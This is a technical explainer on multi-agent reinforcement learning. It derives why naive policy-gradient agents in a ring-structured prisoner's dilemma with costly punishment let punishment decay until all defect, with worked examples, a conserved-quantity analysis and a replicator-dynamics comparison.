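# Why self-interested policy-gradient learners stop punishing and end in universal defection

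## The punishment game and the naive learner

Costly punishment is a standard remedy for a social dilemma, a situation in which each member of a group gains by taking advantage of the others but all lose when everyone does so. In *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning*, a report from the Dutch research institute CWI, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2008) found that a common kind of learning agent cannot sustain punishment. These agents adjust their behaviour to increase their own immediate reward, which includes the immediate loss from punishing but not its later benefit. They therefore stop punishing, and then they all defect.

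Game theory gives some reason to expect cooperation rather than defection. When the same players meet repeatedly, it can be rational to give up some of one's own payoff to punish a defector, and a group that does this can sustain full cooperation.

### The dilemma

The underlying game is the n-player prisoner's dilemma. In each round, n agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Fishing crews on a common stock are a familiar case: a crew cooperates by keeping to its quota and defects by overfishing. Write $C_i$ for what a cooperator earns when $i$ of the other agents cooperate, and $D_i$ for what a defector earns in the same situation. Three conditions on these payoffs define the game:

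- $D_i > C_i$. Whatever the others do, defecting pays more.
- $C_{i+1} > C_i$ and $D_{i+1} > D_i$. Every agent gains when one more of the others cooperates.
- $C_i > (D_i + C_{i-1})/2$. Two agents that both cooperate do better than two agents that take turns at defecting.

The temptation, $g = D_i - C_i$, is what an agent gains in one round by defecting instead of cooperating. It can vary with $i$, but a constant $g$ keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose there are four agents, and each cooperator gives 2 units to each of the other three and forgoes the 1 unit it would have had by defecting.

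| Cooperators among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reward for defecting | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Here, any cooperator would earn 1 more by switching to defection, so the only equilibrium is universal defection. Each agent then earns 1, and would earn 0 if it alone switched to cooperating. If all four cooperated, each would earn 6. Universal defection is therefore a Pareto-deficient equilibrium, meaning that another combination of choices would be better for every agent.

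In the two-player version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) covers at length, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A learning agent with no model of the other players can therefore end up defecting just by comparing what it earned after cooperating with what it earned after defecting.

### The second stage

't Hoen and colleagues add a second stage to each round, following an evolutionary model that Boyd and colleagues published in 2003. After the agents have cooperated or defected, an agent that has observed a defection may impose a penalty, p, on the defector at a cost, k, to itself. The purpose of the cost is to give agents a direct incentive to limit their punishing.

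In the simplest arrangement, four agents form a ring. Agent 1 watches agent 2, agent 2 watches agent 3, agent 3 watches agent 4, and agent 4 watches agent 1. Each agent can punish only the agent it watches and be punished only by the agent watching it. Two probabilities fully describe an agent's behaviour. Its cooperation policy, x, is the probability that it cooperates in the first stage, and its punishment policy, y, is the probability that it punishes if the agent it watches has defected.

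An agent that defects gains g, but its watcher imposes a penalty p with probability y, so it loses yp on average. Cooperating is better when y exceeds g/p, the punishment threshold. With g = 1 and p = 5, the threshold is 0.2, at which the average penalty exactly cancels the gain from defecting.

The ring is favorable to punishers because an agent can punish only a defector, and the defector cannot retaliate. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) discusses what happens without such protection, including retaliation against punishers and "unjust" punishment of cooperators. These problems cannot occur in the ring, so they cannot explain why naive learners fail to sustain punishment there, if they do fail.

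### Who pays for the punishing

Suppose k is 0.5 and only agent 2 defects. If agent 1 punishes it, agent 2 ends the round with 7 − 5 = 2, and agents 3 and 4 end with 4 each. Agent 1 ends with 3.5, but would have had 4 if it had not punished.

An agent that cooperates but leaves punishing to others is a second-order free rider. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) explains that such an agent comes out ahead because it contributes to the common good, so nobody punishes it, and it gives up no payoff to punish others. In the ring, no other agent can punish in agent 1's place, but the incentive is the same. Agent 1 benefits when agents 2 and 3 deter their own neighbours from defecting, whether or not it punishes too.

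The idea comes from social science. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, observed that a person who rewards or punishes others to make them contribute to a common cause is providing a public good, so the free-rider problem recurs for rewarding and punishing. The problem had its present name by 1989, when Heckathorn published *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. Price et al. (2002), who cite Yamagishi (1986) among other sources for the point, argued that second-order free riders should do better than punishers, which makes it hard to see how punishment could have evolved.

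In Oliver's analysis, punishing is rational if the resulting change in other people's behaviour raises the punisher's own expected gain by more than the punisher gives up to punish. In the four-agent game, agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 units a round to agent 1. A punishment that lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.5 units is therefore worthwhile if it raises agent 2's probability of cooperating by more than 25 percentage points in one later round, or by more than 5 points in each of five later rounds. Oliver also noted that rewards go to everyone who cooperates and punishments only to those who do not, so punishers give up less as cooperation spreads.

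Oliver's condition depends on the punisher taking into account how others will respond. A naive learner treats the expected change in others' behaviour as zero, so it has no reason to punish when doing so lowers its own payoff.

### Policy gradient, and what makes a learner naive

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is the rule that sets an agent's probability of taking each action. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by small steps. The agent estimates whether a slightly higher probability of some action would raise its expected reward, and shifts the probability in the direction that does. For a policy parameter $\theta$, which here could be x or y, the step is

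$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \delta \, \frac{\partial V(\theta, \theta_{\text{others}})}{\partial \theta}$$

where $V$ is the agent's expected reward and $\delta$ is the step size. An agent rarely knows $V$ as a formula. In practice it plays, records the rewards that followed each action, and makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. REINFORCE is the classic algorithm of this kind.

In the four-agent dilemma without the punishment stage, an agent that expects m of the other three to cooperate has an expected reward of 2m + (1 − x). The slope with respect to x is −1, or −g in general, so every step of the rule lowers x. The term 2m makes up most of the reward when cooperation is common, but it drops out of the derivative because the agent's own x does not change what the others do in that round.

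Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove the corresponding result for a whole population of REINFORCE learners playing the two-player game. With learning rate α and H rounds between updates, the average motion of an agent's cooperation policy is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2\alpha H g \, x^2 (1-x)^2$$

which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. The population converges to pure defection whatever its initial mix of policies, and it makes no difference whether the agents change partners every round or keep the same partner throughout. Staying together does not help because these agents have no way of making their cooperation depend on how the partner behaved last time.

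A naive learner treats the other agents' policy parameters, $\theta_{\text{others}}$ in the update rule, as fixed, although the others are learning too and their parameters will have changed by the next round. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use "naive learner" in this sense for an agent that follows the gradient of its own expected return upward. A myopic agent, by contrast, ignores the effects of its present action on later rewards.

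An agent can have one of these two properties without the other. Foerster and colleagues' naive learner adds up rewards over many future rounds, so it accounts for retaliation already written into an opponent's present policy, but it ignores how its own behaviour changes what the opponent learns. This distinction disappears in the ring game, where x and y do not depend on earlier rounds. An action there can affect later rewards only by changing what the other agents learn, so an agent that holds the others' policies fixed ignores every effect of its actions on later rewards.

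### The equilibria that naive learners miss

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players play the game many times and can base each move on earlier rounds. In the best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Repeating a game changes which actions are rational for a player. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a standard modern treatment of the general result, the folk theorem. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. By the theorem, if the players care enough about the future, then for every achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than its floor, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game produces those payoffs. In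 the four-agent dilemma without punishment, the floor is 1, which an agent gets by defecting when all the others defect. Universal cooperation gives each agent 6, well above the floor, so the theorem covers it.

The basic proof is a recipe: everyone plays the agreed actions, and when somebody deviates the others hold that player to its floor. The difficulty lies in making the threat credible. A threat that hurts the punishers is empty unless, in Fudenberg and Maskin's words, "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish". Their solutions are to threaten a punisher who shirks with punishment in turn, or to reward punishers afterwards. (With more than two players, and with players who discount the future, the credible version of the theorem needs an extra technical condition.)

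For the ring, a simple rule is enough, provided that all four agents can see who punishes. Each agent cooperates, and punishes its neighbour if the neighbour defects. If anyone ever lets a defection pass, all four defect from then on and never punish again. A defector under this rule earns 7 − 5 = 2 in that round instead of 6, so defecting does not pay. An agent whose turn it is to punish can save 0.5 by shirking, but its income then falls from 6 a round to 1 for good. Let β be its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next round relative to the present one. Punishing is the better choice when

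$$\frac{5\beta}{1-\beta} > 0.5$$

which holds for any β above 1/11. Even a very impatient agent should pay. Costly punishment, irrational in a single round, is here part of an equilibrium in which nobody defects and nobody actually has to punish.

The cooperative equilibrium exists and does not take unusual patience to sustain, but the folk theorem does not explain how agents that start somewhere else would reach it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, stress that the theorem guarantees a continuum of equilibria without indicating which one the players will reach. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes mutual defection as a frequent end point for agents that optimise their own rewards independently. When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of such naive learners on the iterated prisoner's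 dilemma, the pairs earned roughly the payoff for mutual defection, even though their policies could respond to the previous round and so could have played tit-for-tat.

Self-interested policy-gradient learners have a strong tendency to end in universal defection, but they probably don't always do so. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, 2,500 gradient learners with identical learning rates converged to unconditional defection, while a population with varied learning rates settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat and kept most of the gains from cooperation.

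Reciprocity of that sort has one advantage over punishment in the ring, though, because a tit-for-tat player retaliates by defecting, which earns more in that round than cooperating. An agent in the ring that retaliates loses k from its first-stage payoff and gets nothing in the same round to make up for it.

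## Why the gradient on punishing is negative

That loss of k is the only effect punishing has on the punisher's reward in the same round, and it decides which way a naive learner moves its punishment policy. Writing out one agent's expected reward in full shows why. Take an agent K that watches a neighbour, L, while another agent, M, watches K. In the four-agent ring, if K is agent 1, then L is agent 2 and M is agent 4. (The capital K is an agent, and the small k is still the cost of punishing.)

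### The nine outcomes

Agents punish only defections, so only nine combinations of choices by K, L and M need separate treatment. The table below is a version of the one by 't Hoen and colleagues. In it, m is the number of cooperators among the agents other than K and L, and the subscripts on C and D count the cooperators other than K, as before.

| Row | K | L | M punishes K? | K punishes L? | Probability | K's reward |
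|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | – | – | $x_K x_L$ | $C_{m+1}$ |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | – | yes | $x_K(1-x_L)y_K$ | $C_m - k$ |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | – | no | $x_K(1-x_L)(1-y_K)$ | $C_m$ |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | yes | – | $(1-x_K)x_L y_M$ | $D_{m+1} - p$ |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | no | – | $(1-x_K)x_L(1-y_M)$ | $D_{m+1}$ |
| 6 | defects | defects | yes | yes | $(1-x_K)(1-x_L)y_K y_M$ | $D_m - p - k$ |
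| 7 | defects | defects | yes | no | $(1-x_K)(1-x_L)(1-y_K)y_M$ | $D_m - p$ |
| 8 | defects | defects | no | yes | $(1-x_K)(1-x_L)y_K(1-y_M)$ | $D_m - k$ |
| 9 | defects | defects | no | no | $(1-x_K)(1-x_L)(1-y_K)(1-y_M)$ | $D_m$ |

Row 7 corrects an error in the 2008 original, which has $y_K$ instead of $1-y_K$. The original therefore gives rows 6 and 7 the same probability, although K punishes in only one of them, and its nine probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, they total 0.97 if K and L each cooperate half the time and K and M each punish a fifth of the defections they observe.

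This is almost certainly a misprint, but it affects the derivative. When $D_m$ is larger than p, which can easily happen in a large group, the misprinted row adds a false reward for punishing.

### The slope of the punishment policy

K pays for punishing in rows 2, 6 and 8. Added together, their probabilities are

$$y_K(1-x_L)\,\big[\,x_K + (1-x_K)y_M + (1-x_K)(1-y_M)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1, because K either cooperates or defects, and if it defects, M either punishes it or doesn't. The chance that K pays k is therefore just the chance that L defects times the chance that K punishes a defection. K's punishment policy has no other effect on its expected reward. With a constant temptation g, the whole table reduces to

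$$V_K = S_K + (1-x_K)(g - p\,y_M) - k\,y_K(1-x_L)$$

where $S_K$ is what K would earn on average if it always cooperated and never punished. In the four-agent example, $S_K$ is 2 times the expected number of cooperators among the other three. The slope with respect to K's punishment policy is

$$\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial y_K} = -k\,(1-x_L)$$

This gradient is zero if L never defects and negative otherwise. With k = 0.5, it is −0.25 when L defects half the time and −0.05 when L defects one time in ten. It does not depend on the penalty p, so a harsher punishment gives K no more reason to punish. It also does not include the 2 units that K would gain from L's cooperation, because K punishes after L has already chosen.

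The formula gives the average direction of learning, but single updates can go the other way. If K happens to punish in a round when everyone else cooperates, it earns more than usual, and a method such as REINFORCE may then make punishing more probable. Over many rounds these coincidences average out, and the payoff K loses by punishing makes punishing less probable.

How the agent stores its policy makes little difference. Many learners adjust an unbounded number and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which multiplies the slope by $y_K(1-y_K)$. This slows learning when $y_K$ is close to 0 or 1 but doesn't change its direction.

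### The slope of the cooperation policy

The same expression gives the incentive to cooperate:

$$\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial x_K} = p\,y_M - g$$

K becomes more cooperative when $y_M$ is above g/p, the punishment threshold from the previous section, and less cooperative when it is below. 't Hoen and colleagues state the condition more generally, saying that an agent does better by cooperating when the penalties it can expect from all its watchers add up to more than its gain from defecting. With g = 1 and p = 5, the slope for cooperating is 1.5 if M punishes half of K's defections and −0.5 if M punishes a tenth of them. If the temptation varied with the number of cooperators, its average would replace g in this slope, and the slope for punishing would not change.

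M is a naive learner too, and the slope of its own punishment policy is $-k(1-x_K)$. In a small step of learning, K's cooperation and M's punishing therefore change in proportion to

$$\Delta x_K \propto p\,y_M - g, \qquad \Delta y_M \propto -k\,(1-x_K)$$

K has an incentive to cooperate only because M punishes defection, and M is learning to stop punishing. When K defects more often, punishing lowers M's reward more, so M gives it up faster rather than punishing a larger share of K's defections.

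Neither formula involves any other agent's policy. For average updates, a ring of any size therefore splits into separate pairs, each consisting of one agent's cooperation policy and its watcher's punishment policy. K's cooperation is worth 2 units a round to M in the four-agent game, but that benefit does not enter M's average update.

### The effect that the naive gradient leaves out

Punishing benefits K only through its effect on L's learning. If K punishes more, defecting becomes less profitable for L, so L's next update leaves it more cooperative than it otherwise would be, and K earns more in later rounds. The naive gradient omits this effect.

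The effect can outweigh the loss from punishing. Suppose L cooperates half the time and updates after every round with a step size of 0.01, and K raises its punishment policy from 0.5 to 0.6 for a single round. This lowers K's payoff by an average of 0.025. L's next update leaves its cooperation policy 0.005 higher than it would have been, which raises K's payoff by 0.01 a round. After three rounds, K has gained more than it lost. The benefit continues until L's policy reaches 0 or 1, because the slope of L's cooperation policy is the same at every value of that policy. K's gradient includes only the initial loss of 0.025.

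Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly where this effect belongs. They consider an agent that wants to do well over a whole series of policies, as it and the other agents learn, and they split the gradient for this goal into three parts:

- The current-policy part is the ordinary policy gradient.
- The own-learning part covers how the agent's present policy shapes its own later policies.
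- The peer-learning part covers how it shapes the later policies of the others.

A naive learner keeps only the current-policy part. Adding the own-learning part would not help K, because a higher punishment policy now means a higher one after later updates as well, and so more cost. Only the peer-learning part can make punishing worthwhile. (The learning rule of Foerster and colleagues adds a term for this effect.)

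Leaving out the peer-learning part can do more harm than slowing learning. Kim and colleagues trained an agent in a simple two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When the update included the own-learning part but not the peer-learning part, the agent got worse as training went on. With both parts, it converged to a winning strategy. That game has no punishment, but the omission clearly sent the agent in the wrong direction, as it does in the ring.

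### Why more data or more patience does not help

A better estimate would not show K the value of punishing, because more data only brings the estimate closer to $-k(1-x_L)$, the exact gradient of the naive learner's objective. Foerster and colleagues ran the equivalent test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Naive learners averaged −1.98 both when they worked from sampled games and when they had the exact gradient, which amounts to unlimited data.

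A better critic fails for a similar reason. A critic is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, which policy-gradient methods use to make their updates less noisy. In the ring, no policy depends on earlier rounds, so under the current policies, punishing L doesn't change the reward K can expect in later rounds. A perfect critic would therefore give the same value whether or not K had just punished L.

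Raising the discount factor, β, seems more promising, since the benefit of punishing does lie in the future. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, write out the relevant sum for a repeated game in which policies have no memory. Every round has the same expected reward, so the discounted total is that reward divided by 1 − β. The slope for punishing becomes

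$$-\frac{k\,(1-x_L)}{1-\beta}$$

The gradient stays negative when future rounds count, and at β = 0.96 it is 25 times as steep as with no weight on the future. This is because the loss from punishing is summed over many future rounds in which L is assumed to defect exactly as often as before. At the same step size, a more patient naive learner therefore stops punishing sooner. Foerster and colleagues used β = 0.96 for their naive learners, which mostly defected.

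Learning algorithms commonly hold all policies fixed for an episode, a stretch of play that provides the data for the next update, so L changes only between episodes. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, define a naive agent as one that credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. A naive K therefore never credits a punishment with rewards that arrive through L's learning. If K also credited its actions with rewards from later episodes, its data would include the punishment's effect on L's learning, but K would no longer be a naive learner. The effect would also be hard to detect. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when a learner averages over a batch of B games, any one action by another agent shifts its update by only about 1/B, so larger batches make the effect of a single punishment harder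 to trace.

Yang and colleagues tested a closely related case, with rewards in place of punishments. In their Escape Room game, an agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which reduces each of their rewards by 1. Ordinary policy-gradient agents never managed it. The researchers then let agents give some of their own reward to others. In principle this solves the problem, since the agent at the door earns enough to compensate those at the lever. Over 20 runs with two or three players, these agents sometimes succeeded, but results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to delay, because giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

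The occasional successes suggest that agents can reach a good outcome even when an incentive is missing. Agents that explore at random will sometimes pay anyway, and a recipient may learn to pull the lever before the payer learns to stop paying. Agents in the ring could also reach a good outcome if cooperation became established before punishing faded.

### What changes in a larger group

When K reforms a defector, K alone gives up payoff to do so, but everyone benefits. In the four-agent game, L's cooperation produces 6 units a round for the others, of which K receives 2. With 256 agents and the same payoff rule, it would produce 510, and K would still receive 2. K's share of the benefit would fall from a third to less than half a percent, but its return on punishing would not change. A foresighted agent would therefore have as much reason to punish as before, and even more reason to hope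 that another agent does it instead.

If the group divides a fixed benefit, the return itself shrinks as the group grows. Suppose L's cooperation still produced 6 units in total, now split among 255 others. K would receive about 0.024 a round, so a punishment that lowers K's payoff by 0.5 would have to bring about more than 21 extra rounds of cooperation to make up the loss. In the four-agent game, a quarter of a round is enough. (The 256-agent game fails the third condition given earlier for a prisoner's dilemma, though each agent still gets more by defecting.) Many public goods work this way. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies one of them and finds a matching gradient on punishing that is never positive.

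A naive learner ignores the benefit of reforming L, so its slope is $-k(1-x_L)$ in both a ring of four and a ring of 256. But a larger group makes the slope harder to estimate. If every agent cooperates half the time, the standard deviation of K's first-stage reward is about 1.8 with four agents and about 16 with 256, and K has to detect a loss of 0.5 amid that noise. 't Hoen and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is why even their foresighted agents cooperated somewhat less in larger groups. For naive learners, the noise makes the decline in punishing more erratic but doesn't reverse it.

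### Is this just the one-round equilibrium?

A game theorist could object that this result can be derived without calculus. In a single round, an agent that has seen a defection always does better by not spending k on punishment. Every agent can work this out in advance, so nobody expects punishment and everybody defects. On this view, gradient learning only arrives slowly at a result that backward induction gives immediately.

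Defection without punishment is not the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, though the objection is right that the process tends to end there. Suppose all the agents cooperate and each would punish a defection with a probability of at least g/p. Then no agent gains by defecting, and none gains by dropping the threat, because there are no defections to punish. Ruling this equilibrium out requires the further assumption that agents would not carry out a threat that hurts them. Naive learners don't reason this way. They move in small steps from wherever they start, and as Meulemans and colleagues stress, it matters which equilibrium they reach, because some are far worse for everyone than others.

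At the cooperative equilibrium, the gradient on punishing is exactly zero, so naive learners that started there would stay. If L defects at all, even by accident, the gradient becomes negative and K learns to punish less. K's own reward never makes K more likely to punish.

K's punishment policy weakens faster the more often L defects, so punishing disappears fastest where the group most needs it. With k = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the policy takes 120 updates to fall from 0.5 to the threshold of 0.2 if L defects half the time, and 6,000 if L defects one time in a hundred. When defection is rare, punishing can last so long that an observer who stopped watching after a thousand updates could easily take it for stable. While it lasts, it also pushes L towards full cooperation, so the outcome depends on whether L stops defecting before K's punishment policy drops below the threshold. The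 one-round equilibrium can't be used to predict which happens first, because it doesn't include where the policies start or how fast they change.

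## How cooperation unravels during training: a worked example

For average updates, a short calculation shows which happens first. Suppose that all the agents start with the same cooperation policy, x, and the same punishment policy, y. They then stay alike as they learn, and two equations describe the whole group:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p\,y - g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,(1-x)$$

One unit of t corresponds to 100 updates with a step size of 0.01. Because x and y are probabilities, each stops at 0 or 1 if its slope would carry it further. The numerical results below are original calculations from these equations and two variants, not published findings.

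Treating the agents as identical loses very little, because the ring splits into separate pairs of policies and the equations hold for each pair. If the pairs start with different policies, some can end in cooperation and others in defection.

While y is above the punishment threshold, g/p, cooperation rises and punishment falls. If y drops below the threshold while some agents still defect, cooperation starts to fall too. It can't recover, because recovery would require more punishment and y never rises. Cooperation and punishment then both fall to zero.

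### Expensive punishment

This example again uses g = 1 and p = 5, so the threshold is 0.2. Both policies start at 0.5. We set k to 5, so punishing lowers the punisher's payoff as much as the defector's.

| Updates | Cooperation policy x | Punishment policy y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
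| 50 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(These are values for very small steps. With actual steps of 0.01, they differ by about one percentage point at most.)

For the first 14 updates, punishment seems to be working, since cooperation (x) keeps rising. But punishment (y) falls by more than half over the same period. After update 24 nobody punishes, so the game is an ordinary social dilemma again, and x falls by 0.01 per update until everyone defects.

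### Cheap punishment

With k at 0.1 and everything else the same, each update at the start raises x by 0.015 and lowers y by only 0.0005. Cooperation reaches 1 after about 34 updates, with y still at 0.49. Nobody defects any more, so punishing no longer lowers anyone's payoff, and both policies stop changing. The cost of 0.5 used in the earlier examples also leads to full cooperation from the same starting point, with y ending at about 0.455.

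Cooperation can survive even though the gradient on punishing is negative. The downward pressure on y is k(1 − x), which weakens as defection becomes rarer. If k is small enough, the pressure disappears before y falls to the threshold.

### Where the dividing line lies

The two equations have a conserved quantity, a combination of x and y that stays the same throughout learning:

$$E = k\,(1-x)^2 - p\left(y - \frac{g}{p}\right)^2$$

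Differentiating each term with respect to time confirms this. Both terms change at the rate −2k(1 − x)(py − g), so their difference stays constant.

When y starts above the threshold, the sign of E determines the outcome. The second term is zero when y reaches the threshold, so E can't be negative there. If E is negative, defection therefore disappears before punishment falls to the threshold. The first term is zero when cooperation is complete, so E can't be positive there, and if E is positive, punishment falls to the threshold first.

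At x = y = 0.5, E is 0.25k − 0.45, which is zero at k = 1.8. This is the break-even cost. The same formula gives the key values in both examples:

- **k = 5.** E is 0.8. When y is at the threshold, 5(1 − x)² = 0.8, so x = 0.6, which is the peak.
- **k = 0.1.** E is −0.425. When x is 1, 5(y − 0.2)² = 0.425, so y = 0.4915.

Setting E to zero gives the boundary for every possible start. The group reaches full cooperation if

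$$y > \frac{g}{p} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{p}}\,(1-x)$$

This boundary is a straight line that meets full cooperation at the punishment threshold. Its slope depends only on the ratio of the punisher's loss to the defector's. If an agent's cooperation policy and its watcher's punishment policy started at random values between 0 and 1, about 73% of pairs would end in cooperation at k = 0.1, 50% at k = 1.8 and 32% at k = 5.

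Real learners take steps of finite size, so E is not exactly constant. Each step multiplies it by 1 − δ²kp, where δ is the step size. With δ = 0.01 and k = p = 5, that factor is 0.9975. E shrinks slowly but keeps its sign, so the break-even cost is still 1.8.

### Cooperation that only wears down

Punishment that takes little from the punisher's payoff produces full cooperation, but that cooperation is not stable in the usual sense. With x at 1, any value of y above 0.2 is a resting point, so if a disturbance lowers y, nothing pushes it back up.

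Suppose the group has settled at y = 0.4915 with k = 0.1, and a disturbance lowers the cooperation policy from 1 to 0.9. Punishment brings it back to 1, but y ends about 0.0003 lower. This loss grows roughly with the square of the disturbance. Even if all the agents switched to full defection at once, the punishment still in force would restore cooperation and leave y at about 0.455. About 425 separate disturbances of ten percentage points each would bring y down to the threshold.

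This is easier to see by counting defections. Each defection an agent observes lowers its punishment policy by δk on average, which is 0.001 here. The climb from x = 0.5 to full cooperation involves only about eight defections per agent. From y = 0.4915, about 290 more would bring punishment down to the threshold, however widely spaced they were.

### What exploration does

Learning agents normally keep trying actions that look inferior, in case those actions have become worthwhile. The exploration rate, ε, is the share of actions an agent takes at random. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that every random action in the first stage is a defection, so defection never falls below 1%. Each round then lowers y by δkε, and the time until punishment reaches the threshold is

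$$T = \frac{y - g/p}{\delta\,k\,\varepsilon} = \frac{0.4915 - 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ rounds}$$

with one update per round. If half the random actions happened to be cooperation, defection would be 0.5% and the drift would take about 58,000 rounds. The cost and the learning rate in this example are the ones that 't Hoen and colleagues used, and they also set the threshold at 20%.

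The collapse is much faster than the drift. Once y passes 0.2, cooperation falls from 0.99 to almost nothing in about 750 rounds. It stays above 0.9 for the first 420 of these, so most of the fall happens in the last few hundred. A researcher who tracked only the cooperation rate would see no warning for about 29,000 rounds, but one who also recorded the punishment policy would see punishment decline from the start.

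Higher costs shorten the calm period. At k = 0.5, y drifts from 0.455 to the threshold in about 5,100 rounds. Random punishing does not prevent the collapse at this exploration rate, because it sustains y at no more than 1%, far below the 20% that deterrence requires.

Reducing exploration over time, a common practice, helps only if it is fast enough to limit the total number of defections over the whole run. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, that total grows without limit, though very slowly, and y eventually reaches the threshold. Shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t² keeps the total finite, so punishment can survive.

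Economists found the same pattern in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so refusing a low offer is a costly punishment for stinginess. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated two large populations dividing a pie of 40 units, with every possible strategy equally common at the start. Without random behaviour, the proposers settled on offers of 9, because enough responders would still refuse less. When one proposer in 10,000 behaved randomly and the responders did not, offers fell to 1, the lowest possible. Gale and colleagues explain that refusing low offers is under pressure only while somebody makes them, and that random proposers keep making them. (Random behaviour among the responders has the opposite effect and can keep refusal alive.)

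### From policy gradients to replicator dynamics

So far the learner has adjusted the probabilities x and y directly. If it instead stores each policy as some other number, each probability still moves in the same direction as before, but the speeds of x and y change by different amounts, so a different policy can reach its limit first.

In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. With two strategies, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate x(1 − x) times the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting.

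Individual learning can produce the same equation. Take an agent that moves towards whatever action it has just chosen, by an amount proportional to the reward, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability x it cooperates, earns $r_C$ and raises x by $\delta r_C(1-x)$. With probability 1 − x it defects, earns $r_D$ and lowers x by $\delta r_D x$. The average change is

$$x\,\delta r_C(1-x) - (1-x)\,\delta r_D\,x = \delta\,x(1-x)(r_C - r_D)$$

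which is the replicator equation. The proof for games is due to Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*. They studied a probabilistic model of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s, and showed that it converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the theorem and describes replicator dynamics as the limit of the learning update when the step size goes to zero.

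Policy gradients lead to the same equation if the learner measures its steps in the right way. An ordinary gradient step depends on which number the agent stores. The natural gradient removes this dependence by measuring a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the actions. Applied to an expected reward, it gives exactly the replicator equation, as *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives. (The measure of distance is the Fisher metric, a standard tool of statistics.)

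The most common policy gradient instead applies the ordinary gradient to numbers that a softmax function converts into probabilities. With two actions, softmax is the logistic (sigmoid) function. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the resulting equation resembles the replicator equation but has an additional factor, the action's current probability. An agent that rarely takes an action is therefore slow to take it more often, even after that action has become the better choice.

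Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this with matching pennies, in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The learner's opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The softmax learner adapted to the switch much more slowly than Hedge, a discrete-time equivalent of replicator dynamics. They then changed one line of the standard algorithm to remove the extra factor, and proved that the new rule applies a natural gradient to the softmax output.

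Writers do not always distinguish the two rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, another name for Hedge. That is close enough for many purposes, but in the punishment game, the extra factor in policy gradient determines whether lasting cooperation is possible.

### Replicator dynamics in the punishment game

With the replicator factor on both policies, the equations become

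$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(p\,y - g), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y(1-y)(1-x)$$

Dividing one by the other and integrating gives a new conserved quantity:

$$k\ln x - g\ln y - (p-g)\ln(1-y)$$

To find the break-even cost, set its value at x = y = 0.5 equal to its value at full cooperation with y at the threshold. With g = 1 and p = 5, this gives

$$k = \frac{5\ln 2 + \ln 0.2 + 4\ln 0.8}{\ln 2} \approx 1.39$$

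which is somewhat lower than 1.8. Above it, the course of events is familiar. At k = 5, cooperation peaks at 0.61 and then collapses. At k = 0.1, the group approaches full cooperation with y at about 0.488.

Under these equations, defection shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. Its total over all future time is therefore finite, and so is the total fall in y.

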